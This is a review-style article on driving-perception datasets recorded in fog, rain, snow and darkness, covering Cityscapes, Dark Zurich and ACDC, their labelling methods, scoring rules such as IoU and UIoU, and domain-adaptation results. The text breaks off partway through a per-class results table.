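# Driving perception datasets recorded in bad weather, at night and in different cities

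## How driving perception is scored and what can change between training and test

Driving perception is the part of an automated car or driver-assistance system that turns sensor readings into a description of the road, such as where the asphalt ends, which pixels belong to a pedestrian and how far away the next car is. Nearly all such systems learn from examples. Researchers or companies record traffic from a car fitted with sensors, annotators label part of the recording, and a neural network trains on the labelled data. Most of this data comes from clear days in a few places. Networks trained on it lose accuracy in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and often in a city whose streets and vehicles look different. Several research groups have recorded datasets to measure this loss.

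The size of the performance loss is hard to determine because any score depends on the task, the sensor, the scoring rule and every difference between the training and test data.

### Tasks and sensors

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class such as road, car or person. It does not separate objects of the same class, so two parked cars that overlap in the image form a single patch of "car". Object detection draws a separate box around each object. In 2D, the box is a rectangle in the image. *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based 3D Object Detection Methods for Autonomous Driving* (Valverde, Moutinho and Zacchi, 2025) defines a 3D box by its centre, length, width, height, heading angle and class. A car that has to brake needs the 3D box because a rectangle in an image does not give the object's distance.

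Cameras record colour and texture at high resolution, but a single camera does not measure depth, and many different 3D scenes can produce the same picture. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser beams and detecting their reflections, which produces a cloud of 3D points. Radar uses radio waves to measure both distance and how fast an object is approaching or receding. Its returns are sparser than lidar points and less exact in position. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which presents a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with all three sensors, gives the usual range of lidar as 50 to 150 metres and that of radar as 200 to 300 metres.

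Weather and darkness affect cameras, lidar and radar differently. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate cameras as poor in rain and fog and medium at night. They rate lidar as medium in rain, poor in fog and high at night, and radar as high in all three conditions. Ratings like these are a rough guide at best, because sensors differ a lot between manufacturers.

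### Cityscapes

Most segmentation experiments on bad weather use the same clear-daytime training set, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) describe in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They recorded it in 50 cities, mostly German, in spring, summer and fall, with a stereo camera behind the windshield. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they believed such conditions need their own datasets and techniques.

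Annotators labelled 5,000 Cityscapes images in fine detail, spending more than an hour and a half on each. The dataset uses 2,975 of these for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and the organisers keep the test labels private. All the images from a given city are in the same group. A Cityscapes score therefore already reflects some change of city between training and test, though only within central Europe and with the same camera system.

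The annotators used 30 classes, of which 19 count towards the score. They could also mark a pixel as void when they could not tell what it showed, and void pixels do not count. This rule has little effect on clear days. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of all pixels, and on 98% after excluding pixels that either had marked void. In a night image the unclear area can be much larger, and leaving it out removes the hardest part of the test.

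Even within this fair-weather set, differences in light can change scores by a few points without any fog or darkness. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the validation images and found that it scored 4.5 points higher than usual on test images from cold days, which tended to be cloudy, and 0.9 points lower on those from warm, sunny days. They guess that this is because clouds soften shadows.

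### Scoring segmentation

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of pixels that either the model or the annotator gave that class:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For each class, true positives (TP) are the pixels that both the model and the annotator assigned to the class, false positives (FP) are those that only the model did, and false negatives (FN) are those that only the annotator did. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the unweighted average of IoU over classes.

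Suppose a test set has 10,000 pixels, 9,800 of road and 200 of person. A model labels 100 of the person pixels correctly and the other 100 as road. It also labels 50 road pixels as person.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 9,750 | 100 | 50 | 9,750 / 9,900 = 98.5% |
| Person | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 / 250 = 40.0% |

The model labelled 98.5% of the pixels correctly, but its mIoU is 69.2% because the person class covers only 2% of the picture yet makes up half of the mean. The same 150 wrong pixels lower the IoU of the road class by 1.5 points and that of the person class by 60.

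Each of the 19 Cityscapes classes has a weight of one nineteenth in the mIoU. If a model's IoU on trains falls from 80% to zero, its mIoU falls by 4.2 points. A small decline in every class can lower the mIoU by the same amount, so the per-class scores are needed to tell the two cases apart.

Cordts and colleagues calculate mIoU from pixels added up over the whole test set, not image by image. A pedestrian close to the camera can therefore outweigh a dozen distant ones, so they proposed a second score weighted by object size. For the same reason, the mIoU on a mixed set of fog, rain and night images need not equal the average of the separate scores for the three conditions.

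### Scoring detection

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Detectors attach a confidence to each box, and keeping only the most confident boxes tends to raise precision but lowers recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

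Scoring detections requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. KITTI, an older German dataset used in much of the early work on 3D detection, counts a predicted car as correct if the intersection over union (IoU) of its box with the true box is above 0.7. For pedestrians and bicycles, the threshold is 0.5. Small objects score poorly under this rule. If a pedestrian's box is 60 centimetres wide and the prediction is 70 centimetres off to the side, the boxes do not touch and the IoU is zero.

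Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes in nuScenes by the distance between their centres on the ground. They calculate AP with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and average over the four limits and ten classes. They leave out the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. The misplaced pedestrian is then a miss at 0.5 metres and a hit at the other three limits. An AP under KITTI's rule and an mAP under the nuScenes rule are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful result.

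The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes to the question of whether the detector found the objects:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + the sum, over five errors, of (1 − min(1, error))]

The five errors are in position (metres), size (one minus the IoU once the boxes are aligned), heading (radians), speed (metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. They cover only predictions within 2 metres of a real object. Half of the NDS comes from mAP and half from the five errors. An error of 1 or more adds nothing to the score.

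In the nuScenes paper, PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses only camera images, had almost the same mAP on the test set (30.5% and 30.4%), but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. The average speed error was 0.32 metres per second for PointPillars and 1.55 for MonoDIS, which accounts for 6.8 points of the 6.9-point difference in NDS. The differences in the other four errors nearly cancel out. A detector's NDS can therefore fall in the rain even if it doesn't miss more cars.

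### Three kinds of shift

The data on which a model trains with labels is the source domain, and the different data on which researchers test it is the target domain. Three sorts of difference between them matter most for driving:

- Condition shift, a change in weather or light.
- City shift, a change of place, with its roads, buildings, vehicles and traffic rules.
- Sensor shift, a change of camera, lidar or mounting.

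Simulated corruption, in which a computer adds fog or rain to a clear image, changes the condition and leaves the place and the sensor alone. Real recordings are rarely so clean. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, took PointRCNN, a lidar detector, and trained and tested it on several datasets. KITTI comes from around Karlsruhe, on clear days, with a 64-beam lidar. The nuScenes data comes from Boston and Singapore, partly in rain and at night, with a 32-beam lidar. These are the APs for cars in 3D, under KITTI's overlap rule and at its middle level of difficulty:

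| Trained on | Tested on | AP |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 68.9 |
| KITTI | nuScenes | 8.3 |
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 21.2 |

The detector trained on KITTI almost completely fails on nuScenes. Rain, darkness, cars from other countries and a lidar with half as many beams were all introduced at the same time, so we can't tell from the two scores how much of the drop each one caused.

Some of the loss has little to do with where the detector was trained. Even the detector trained on nuScenes scores only 21.2 on nuScenes. Wang and colleagues suspect the dataset's sparse lidar, since few beams hit a distant car. The same detector scored higher on two American datasets with denser scans, 25.0 on Lyft and 30.8 on Waymo, which fits this explanation.

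Researchers can narrow down which change affects a score by holding one factor fixed. In *ACDC*, a set of fog, night, rain and snow images from Switzerland, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) argue that location doesn't affect the comparison with Cityscapes because both datasets come from central Europe. That seems roughly fair, since Cityscapes' *Fine annotations* page lists Zurich. But they filmed with a GoPro, so the cameras still differ.

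### What the model had to learn from

A source-only model is trained on the source domain and tested on the target domain without any adjustment, like the KITTI detector on nuScenes. A fully supervised model, which many papers call the oracle, is trained with labels from the target domain. The gap between their scores, here 21.2 minus 8.3 or 12.9 points, measures how much is lost by training on source data instead of target data. The fall from 68.9 to 8.3 also includes the effect of whatever makes nuScenes harder for any detector.

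The gap depends on both the fully supervised score and the source-only score. A small or poorly labelled target training set gives a weak fully supervised model, which makes the gap small. The source-only score depends on the choice of source data. Among the source-only results that *VFM-UDA++* (2025) lists for Cityscapes, a method called Rein gets 66.4% mIoU after training on images from the video game GTA5 and 78.4% after training on three synthetic datasets. A different model gets 83.0% after training on real datasets other than Cityscapes.

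Researchers try to close the gap without target labels in two ways. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the model may train on unlabelled target images or scans. A common method is self-training, in which the model labels the target data itself and trains on the labels that look reliable. In domain generalization, the model is trained without any target data. Developers instead vary the colours and styles of the source images, or try to make the network ignore such differences.

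Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, report that the field has moved towards foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on images from the web. This blurs the definition of domain generalization, because it is hard to claim that a network pre-trained on a huge web collection was never trained on foggy streets, even if that collection included no images from the particular test set.

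Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *ST3D*, a self-training method for lidar detectors, express progress as the share of the gap that a method closes:

closed gap = (adapted − source-only) / (fully supervised − source-only)

For a detector moved from Waymo to KITTI, 3D AP was 27.5 with source-only training, 61.8 after adaptation with ST3D and 73.5 with full supervision, so ST3D closed 75% of the gap. This share can exceed 100% because full supervision is a reference point, not an upper limit. When Yang and colleagues also used the average size of cars in KITTI and scored the boxes as seen from above, the adapted detector scored 85.8 and the fully supervised one 83.3, probably because the adapted detector had learned from Waymo's many labels as well as from KITTI's scans.

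Papers also use the percent sign loosely, for both percentage points and relative changes. A fall in mIoU from 80% to 70% is 10 percentage points, or 12.5% in relative terms. A fall from 20% to 10% is also 10 points, but 50% in relative terms. Yang and colleagues report a drop of "over 45%" when a detector trained on Waymo is tested on KITTI. In their table, the source-only model scores 46 points below the fully supervised one, which is a relative drop of 63%. The choice of measure can even change which model appears to lose more. A model that falls from 80% to 60% loses more points than one that falls from 40% to 25%, but a smaller share of its original score.

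## Dark Zurich and the problem of labelling what people cannot see

Parts of a night image are often so dark that nobody can tell what they show. Skipping them, as Cityscapes does with unclear pixels, makes the test easier, but having annotators guess leads to wrong labels. BDD100K, a large driving dataset from North America, has 345 night images with detailed labels. About 70% of them contain severe labelling errors, often black sky labelled as building, according to *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2019).

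To solve this, they photographed the same streets by day so that annotators could look up what was in the dark areas. They called the dataset Dark Zurich. A year later, *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) added 50 labelled images to the original 151 and improved their method for adapting daytime models to the night.

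### Driving the same laps by day, at twilight and at night

The group drove several laps in separate parts of Zurich and repeated each lap over the course of a day, from daylight through twilight into the night. A GoPro Hero 5 on top of the windshield filmed at 1080p and logged GPS positions. The researchers paired each dark image with the daytime image that had the nearest GPS position. The two views are similar because the car followed the same route, but they don't match pixel for pixel, and they show different cars and pedestrians.

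| Part | Day | Twilight | Night | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training laps | 3,041 | 2,920 | 2,416 | None |
| Validation lap | 50 | 0 | 50 | Night images only |
| Test lap | 151 | 0 | 151 | Night images only |

Dark Zurich contains 8,779 images. The training images are one second apart. On the validation and test laps, the researchers kept one night image every 50 metres or 20 seconds, whichever came first. The 151 test images therefore cover at most 7.5 kilometres of road.

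That is small, but the alternatives in 2019 were smaller or less precisely labelled. Nighttime Driving, which Dai and Van Gool published in 2018, has 50 coarsely labelled night images. WildDash, a set of difficult road scenes, had 13 finely labelled night images. *MULTIAQUA* (2025), a paper on a maritime dataset, still names Nighttime Driving and Dark Zurich as the two sets researchers commonly use for night driving.

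### Labelling in two passes

Annotators went over each night image twice.

1. They looked at the night image alone and marked every region that they could assign without any doubt to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, or that clearly belonged to none of them. Everything else became the invalid region. At this stage they recorded only where they could see, not what they saw.
2. They then labelled the classes with the daytime image next to the night image. If a black area turned out to be sidewalk, they labelled it as sidewalk, but it remained marked as invalid.

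The night and daytime images do not line up exactly, so the annotators drew the borders inside invalid regions cautiously and left a strip unlabelled where they were unsure. Anything they could not identify even with the daytime image got no label and does not count towards the score.

The 201 annotated Dark Zurich images contain 366.8 million labelled pixels, of which 90.2 million, or 25%, are invalid. At 1080p the images have about 417 million pixels, so roughly 12% have no label. The invalid share differs a lot between laps. In the 2019 version, 21% of the labelled pixels in the 151 test images were invalid. Subtracting those counts from the 2020 totals gives about 35% for the 50 validation images.

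Two people independently labelled 20 of the images. They agreed on the class of 93.5% of the labelled pixels and on the invalid mask for 95%. Agreement on Cityscapes is a few points higher, so the daytime image brings night labels fairly close to daytime quality.

A daytime photo shows where the wall and the sidewalk are, but not whether a person in dark clothes stood there that night, so a pedestrian whom annotators could not make out in the night image would be missing from the labels. The two passes therefore mostly recover dark pixels that belong to things that do not move. ACDC later reused the labelling method for other weather, and MUSES, a newer dataset from ETH Zurich, extends it to uncertainty about individual objects.

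### Scoring a model that can leave pixels out

The invalid mask also lets researchers score models that mark some pixels as unrecognisable. Marking these pixels is useful in a car because the rest of the driving system can treat an unknown area with caution, whereas it would treat an area wrongly labelled as empty road as safe.

The model needs no extra training for this. A segmentation network normally gives each pixel a probability for each of the 19 classes and picks the highest. Sakaridis and colleagues set a confidence threshold, and any pixel whose highest probability falls below it becomes invalid. They then calculate the uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU) for each class:

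UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

True invalids (TI) are pixels of the class that both the model and the annotator marked invalid. False invalids (FI) are pixels of the class that the model marked invalid but the annotator could recognise. If the model marks nothing invalid, both are zero and UIoU equals ordinary IoU. This always happens at a threshold of 1/19, because the highest of 19 probabilities cannot be lower than that.

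Suppose a test set has 1,000 sidewalk pixels. 700 are clearly visible, and the other 300 are in a dark patch that the annotator marked as invalid and identified as sidewalk from the daytime image. A model labels 600 of the visible sidewalk pixels correctly and 100 as road. It labels 100 of the pixels in the dark patch correctly and 200 as road. It also labels 50 visible road pixels as sidewalk.

| Threshold | TP | TI | FP | FN | FI | UIoU |
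|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest: the model labels everything | 700 | 0 | 50 | 300 | 0 | 700 / 1,050 = 66.7% |
| Medium: the dark patch becomes invalid | 600 | 300 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 900 / 1,050 = 85.7% |
| High: 200 visible pixels that were right also become invalid | 400 | 300 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 700 / 1,050 = 66.7% |

Marking the dark patch as invalid raises the score by 19 points, but marking too much of the visible sidewalk as invalid cancels that gain. For the sidewalk class, marking a visible pixel as invalid lowers the score as much as labelling it wrongly. Over all classes, a wrong label lowers the score more because it also counts as a false positive for the class the model predicted.

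Sakaridis and colleagues prove that some confidence threshold gives a class a UIoU above its IoU if the model is less confident on every invalid pixel than on any valid one and at least one of the class's errors lies in an invalid region. No real network fully meets the first condition. On the Dark Zurich test images, each of the four models they tried had a best UIoU 2 to 3 points above its ordinary mIoU. This slightly overstates the gain, because they chose the threshold using test-set scores, and a carmaker would have to choose one in advance.

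UIoU also gives a model that recognises the dark sidewalk no more credit than one that marks it as invalid. It measures whether a model is confident in the right places, not how well it recognises things in the dark. The later methods in this section are mostly compared on ordinary mIoU, although *NPSim* (2025), a project on turning daytime photos into realistic night images, plans to use AUIoU, a variant of UIoU introduced with ACDC.

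### Adapting a daytime model by way of twilight

The 2019 method is called GCMA (guided curriculum model adaptation) and the 2020 version MGCDA (map-guided curriculum domain adaptation). Both start from RefineNet, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, and use no labels from Dark Zurich. The idea is that a model copes better with a small step into the dark than with a large one. MGCDA works as follows:

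1. CycleGAN, a network that learns to transfer the look of one set of images to another, turns the Cityscapes images into twilight and night versions. The scene stays the same, so the human labels still apply.
2. The daytime model labels the real daytime images from Zurich. It then trains on them, together with the twilight versions of Cityscapes, and becomes a twilight model.
3. The twilight model labels the real twilight images. The daytime model labels their daytime counterparts, and MGCDA uses those predictions to correct the twilight labels.
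4. The twilight model trains on the corrected twilight images and the night versions of Cityscapes, and becomes the night model.

The real night images serve only to train CycleGAN. The segmentation network itself never trains on them.

To correct the labels in step 3, MGCDA has to move the daytime prediction to the viewpoint of the darker image. A depth network estimates the distance to each daytime pixel, and matching points in the two images show how the camera moved between them. MGCDA uses these to place each daytime pixel in 3D space and calculate where it would appear in the darker image. For 1,852 of the 2,920 twilight images, however, it found fewer than 14 reliable matching points and used GCMA's simpler filter instead. That filter shifts the borders in the daytime prediction to nearby colour edges in the dark image and tends to wipe out small objects such as traffic signs. MGCDA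 therefore used the geometry that distinguishes it from GCMA for only 37% of the pairs.

MGCDA then takes a weighted average of the two predictions for each pixel. If F₁ is the confidence of the daytime prediction and F₂ that of the dark one, the daytime prediction gets the weight

αF₁ / (F₂ + αF₁)

Normally α is 0.6. A daytime prediction with 90% confidence then gets a weight of 57% against a dark prediction with 40% confidence. α falls to 0.3 if one prediction shows something that moves, such as a car, and the other gives that class a probability of 20% or less, because the car may have driven off. In this example, that lowers the daytime prediction's weight to 40%.

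### Results in 2020

Sakaridis and colleagues compared MGCDA with two source-only models and several rival methods on three night sets. BDD100K-night consists of 87 images from BDD100K whose labels they had checked for obvious errors. All scores are mIoU in percent:

| Model | Dark Zurich test | Nighttime Driving | BDD100K-night |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet, source-only | 28.5 | 31.5 | 26.6 |
| DeepLab-v2, source-only | 28.8 | 32.6 | 22.9 |
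| AdaptSegNet | 30.4 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| ADVENT | 29.7 | 34.7 | 22.6 |
| BDL | 30.8 | 34.7 | 22.8 |
| DMAda | 32.1 | 36.1 | 28.3 |
| GCMA | 42.0 | 45.6 | 33.2 |
| MGCDA | 42.5 | 49.4 | 34.9 |

The Dark Zurich scores include the invalid pixels that annotators could label from the daytime image, so the test is harder than under Cityscapes' rule, which leaves such pixels out.

AdaptSegNet, ADVENT and BDL start from DeepLab-v2 and try to train it so that a second network can't distinguish its responses to day images from its responses to night images. This improved scores by at most 2 points on Dark Zurich and not at all on BDD100K-night. It also made the models worse at labelling sky, where *Refign* (2022), a later adaptation method, reports an IoU of 18.0% for DeepLab-v2 and between 1% and 2% for all three adapted models. MGCDA reached 55.8% on sky. DMAda, Dai and Van Gool's 2018 method, already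 used twilight images, but not restyled images or daytime counterparts.

Most of MGCDA's gain came from the restyled images. After training on the night versions of Cityscapes alone, RefineNet rose from 28.5 to 40.2. The quality of the restyling mattered, because the same test gave only 37.1 when CycleGAN had trained on small crops instead of whole images. Real images were harder to use:

| Version of MGCDA | Dark Zurich test |
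|---|---|
| Straight to night, without twilight images | 33.6 |
| With twilight images, all in one stage | 34.0 |
| First twilight, then night | 38.2 |
| With labels corrected by GCMA's filter | 40.3 |
| With labels corrected by warping (full MGCDA) | 42.5 |

Adapting the model in two stages, through twilight, improves its score by about 4 points. Adding real images to the restyled Cityscapes images made the model worse until the daytime predictions were used to correct the labels, after which the real images added 2.3 points.

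GCMA, with the filter and the poorer restyling, scored 42.0, while the version of MGCDA with the same filter and the better restyling scored 40.3. The better images may hurt in combination with the rest of the method, but it seems at least as likely that differences of a point or two on 151 images are partly noise.

Brightening night images before giving them to the unchanged daytime model, a much simpler approach, made the model less accurate. RefineNet's score fell from 28.5 to 23.0 with a standard contrast method, to 22.4 and 17.9 with two networks for enhancing dark images, and to 7.2 when CycleGAN turned night into day. The processed images look better to a person but still differ from the daytime images on which the model trained. Daytime images of the same places are useful even after training. Warping daytime predictions onto the night test images raised MGCDA's score from 42.5 to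 44.1. A car could do this only on streets for which it carried daytime images.

### Later scores

MGCDA is now a historical baseline. The following scores come from *Refign* and from *Condition-Invariant Semantic Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method called CISS. All the models were adapted from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich without target labels, and none was trained on BDD100K.

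| Method | Dark Zurich test | BDD100K-night |
|---|---|---|
| MGCDA | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| DANIA | 47.0 | 27.0 |
| DAFormer | 53.8 | 33.8 or 27.7 |
| HRDA | 55.9 | 40.2 |
| *Refign*, on top of DAFormer | 56.2 | 35.2 |
| MIC, on top of HRDA | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| CISS, on top of HRDA | 60.7 | 41.8 |

The largest improvement came with DAFormer, which replaced the older convolutional networks with a transformer, the type of network used in most current AI models. HRDA added training at higher resolution. *Refign* returned to the idea of warping daytime predictions, but warped them directly onto the night images during self-training, and gained 2.4 points over DAFormer. With HRDA and a network already trained on Cityscapes, it reached 63.9. However, the daytime counterparts may not be essential for training. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation with Pseudo Label Self-Refinement* (2023)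 reports 58.4 without them, by having the model correct its own labels.

The newest papers use the 50 validation images instead, which are far harder than the test images. In *PEPR* (2026), a source-only RefineNet scores 15.2 on the validation lap and DeepLab-v2 12.1, compared with 28.5 and 28.8 on the test lap. This fits the larger share of invalid pixels in the validation images. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) and *Ultra* (2026) both report 52.8 on the validation lap, which each presents as the best result so far. That score may well represent more progress than 60.7 on the test lap, but the two can't be compared directly. On Nighttime Driving, where all papers use the same images, *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning* reached 59.3, about 10 points more than MGCDA.

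The leaderboard of the public competition, CodaLab's *UIoU Dark Zurich at Vision for All Seasons Workshop, CVPR 2020 (deprecated)* (2020), shows a higher number, with a top entry of 72.39 in December 2026. This may not be an mIoU, since the competition is named after UIoU. The leaderboard lists user names and scores but not methods. Entrants cannot train on the test labels, because the organisers would withhold them permanently, as Sakaridis wrote on the competition's forum in reply to kangxinxin (2020), *where can i find gt and rgb file in the dataset*.

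### What 201 images from one city can establish

Large differences between methods on Dark Zurich are probably real. GCMA and MGCDA beat the source-only models by 13 points or more on the test lap, and they also led on Nighttime Driving and BDD100K-night, which neither method had used for training.

Dark Zurich cannot be used to measure how much darkness lowers a model's score, because only its night images have labels and there is no daytime score on the same streets for comparison. Comparing a Dark Zurich score with a Cityscapes score does not isolate the effect of darkness, since the camera and streets also differ. There are also no labelled night images for training, so there is no fully supervised model from the same laps to show what score is attainable. The share of the gap that MGCDA closed is therefore unknown.

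Rare classes are the weakest part of the test. GCMA, MGCDA and all four competing methods scored 0.0% on the bus class, and the best later model in the CISS comparison reached 18.5%. HRDA, MIC and CISS can recognise buses at night, since they scored between 74% and 83% on them in the night images of ACDC without any further training. The test lap probably contains only a handful of buses, and they are hard to see or easy to confuse with something else. This has to be inferred from the scores because Sakaridis and colleagues published the number of labelled pixels per class, not the number of objects. If CISS did as well on Dark Zurich's buses as on ACDC's, its mIoU would rise by 3.6 points, which is more than the gap between many published methods.

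The truck class likewise determines whether MGCDA or GCMA ranks higher. MGCDA's IoU for trucks was 66.0% and GCMA's was 39.2%. Without that class, GCMA would have beaten MGCDA by 0.9 points instead of losing by 0.5. On ACDC's night images, GCMA scored higher, at 42.9 to MGCDA's 40.8.

The ranking of methods changes even more on BDD100K-night, which was recorded in the United States. DANIA scores 4.5 points higher than MGCDA on Dark Zurich but 7.9 points lower on BDD100K-night. MIC scores 4.3 points higher than HRDA on Dark Zurich but 0.6 points lower on BDD100K-night, and in 2023 Sakaridis and colleagues took this as a sign that MIC had overfitted to Dark Zurich. They may be right, but a 0.6-point gap measured on 87 images is weak evidence. The two papers also report different BDD100K-night scores for DAFormer, 33.8 and 27.7, although both report 53.8 on Dark Zurich.

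CISS drops from 60.7 on Dark Zurich to 41.8 on BDD100K-night, and about 8 of those 19 points come from trains and motorcycles. CISS scores 91.8% and 55.4% on these classes in Zurich and 0.0% on both in BDD100K-night, where no other method in the comparison scores above 0.2% on either. With so few images, these scores could depend on a few objects, so the full drop may not be due to the move to North America.

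Larger night sets exist, such as NightCity, which has 2,998 training and 1,299 test images with the same 19 classes (*Recognition-Oriented Low-Light Image Enhancement based on Global and Pixelwise Optimization*, 2025). *PIG* (2024), a paper on night-time segmentation, reports that DAFormer and HRDA, adapted from Cityscapes to NightCity, score 33.1 and 38.4 on the NightCity test images, around 20 points below their results on Dark Zurich. HRDA's IoU on NightCity is 61.9% for buses but only 13.1% for sky, compared with 70.5% for sky on Dark Zurich.

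## ACDC and its fog, night, rain and snow images of Swiss roads

The 2021 version of ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, has 4,006 labelled images of Swiss roads, about 1,000 each for fog, night, rain and snow. It includes labels for training, while Dark Zurich covers only darkness and has no labelled night images for training. Researchers still use ACDC to test models trained on Cityscapes, for example in *ICM* (2026), which presents an adaptation method.

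### Recording and labelling

Sakaridis and colleagues again filmed with a GoPro. Each recording contains a single condition, and they chose recordings in which that condition was severe. They also drove the same routes in clear daytime weather, so every adverse-condition image has a matching clear-weather image taken from nearly the same spot.

In Dark Zurich, the partner was simply the image with the nearest GPS position. This can go wrong on a route with a loop, because the car may pass the same crossing twice and face a different way the second time. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues therefore matched whole drives. They looked for the pairs with the smallest total distance, under the rule that the partners stay in driving order:

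C(i, j) = d(i, j) + the smallest C(i − 1, k) with k ≤ j

Here d(i, j) is the distance between adverse image i and clear image j. C(i, j) is the smallest possible total for the first i adverse images when image i is paired with clear image j. The algorithm calculates C from the first image to the last, picks the end point with the smallest total and traces the pairs back to the start.

ACDC has 1,600 training images, 406 validation images and 2,000 test images. The training and test images show different places.

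Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 13,000 hours in total. This is more than twice the time per image for Cityscapes, and *Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Kerim, 2022) mentions the labelling time as a drawback of using real bad-weather data. The annotators worked in two passes, as for Dark Zurich. In the second pass they could look at the original video as well as the clear partner. The video helps with moving objects, since a pedestrian who is hard to make out in one frame may be easy to see a second later. The annotators had only 20 minutes for this pass, not counting quality control, and gave priority to traffic participants and to distant or unclear objects.

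About 85% of all pixels got a label in the first pass. Another 7.5% are invalid but got a label in the second pass, and the last 7.5% have no label. The test therefore includes about half of the unclear area. Invalid pixels make up 8% of the labelled pixels, compared with 25% in Dark Zurich.

A revised version from 2025 includes the clear partners in the dataset, for a total of 8,012 images, and labels 1,503 of these partners, bringing the number of labelled images to 5,509. The labels are now panoptic, meaning they give each pixel a class and also separate individual cars and people. ACDC can therefore also be used for object detection, although traffic lights and signs have no boxes. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) adds these by drawing boxes around the patches of traffic-light and sign pixels in the segmentation labels.

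### Comparison with BDD100K, WildDash and smaller sets

BDD100K has 100,000 labelled images, far more than ACDC, but little bad weather. *Time To Shine* (Rothmeier, 2024) lists 0.2% of them as fog, or about 200 images, 8.0% as rain and 8.9% as snow. (The same table lists ACDC as 25% clear, presumably because it counts the night images as clear.) Only 10,000 BDD100K images have segmentation labels. Sakaridis and colleagues checked them all and found 1,346 with fog, night, rain or snow, and many of the night labels are wrong.

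WildDash covers more kinds of difficulty than ACDC, but has few images of each. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) lists several other sets, such as Raincouver, that each add some adverse condition. Most older sets are small and cover one condition. The ACDC paper describes ACDC as ten times larger than any competitor in fog, night and rain. This holds for night only if BDD100K is excluded, because it has 345 night images, about a third as many as ACDC.

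ACDC is no longer the largest dataset of its kind. IIIT, an Indian research institute, has published IDD-AW, with 5,000 labelled images of unstructured roads in rain, fog, snow and low light. Each comes with a near-infrared image of the same scene. MUSES, by Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, is smaller, with 2,500 labelled images, but includes data from sensors other than the camera.

### Scores with and without ACDC labels

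Sakaridis and colleagues tested five convolutional networks trained on Cityscapes, and trained four of them on ACDC's labels for comparison. These are the mIoU scores on the ACDC test images:

| Model | Labels from | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| DeepLabv2 | Cityscapes | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 38.0 |
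| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.6 |
| DANet | Cityscapes | 34.7 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 33.3 | 33.1 |
| HRNet | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7 | 55.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepLabv2 | ACDC | 54.5 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ACDC | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

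HRNet trained on Cityscapes scores 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC, a gap of 45 points. Training with ACDC labels raises its ACDC score to 75.0 and narrows the gap to about 5 points, even though ACDC has fewer training images than Cityscapes (1,600 against 2,975). For DeepLabv2, which scores 65.1 on the Cityscapes validation images, the gap narrows from 27 points to about 10.

DeepLabv2 scores 47.1 after training with labels for 100 ACDC images, which closes just over half of the gap between 38.0 and 55.3. With labels for 200 images, it scores 49.3.

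Every model scores lowest at night, with or without ACDC labels. The gap between the two versions of a model is usually also largest at night, at 45 points for HRNet and 36 for DeepLabv3+. DeepLabv2 is an exception, with a gap of 21 points in fog and 15 at night.

Of the four networks, HRNet performs best with ACDC labels and worst without them. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that powerful networks overfit to Cityscapes. To test this, they trained one HRNet on both datasets. It scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, about as good as two separately trained networks. One network can evidently learn both datasets, but this doesn't show that HRNet's size causes its poor source-only score. To show that, they would have had to vary the size and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

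### Which classes fail

The next table lists IoU scores of DeepLabv3+ for selected classes. The first number in each cell comes from the model trained on Cityscapes, and the second from a model trained on ACDC images of the given condition.

| Class | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 82.3 / 93.8 | 73.0 / 94.7 | 74.4 / 92.8 | 73.9 / 91.9 |
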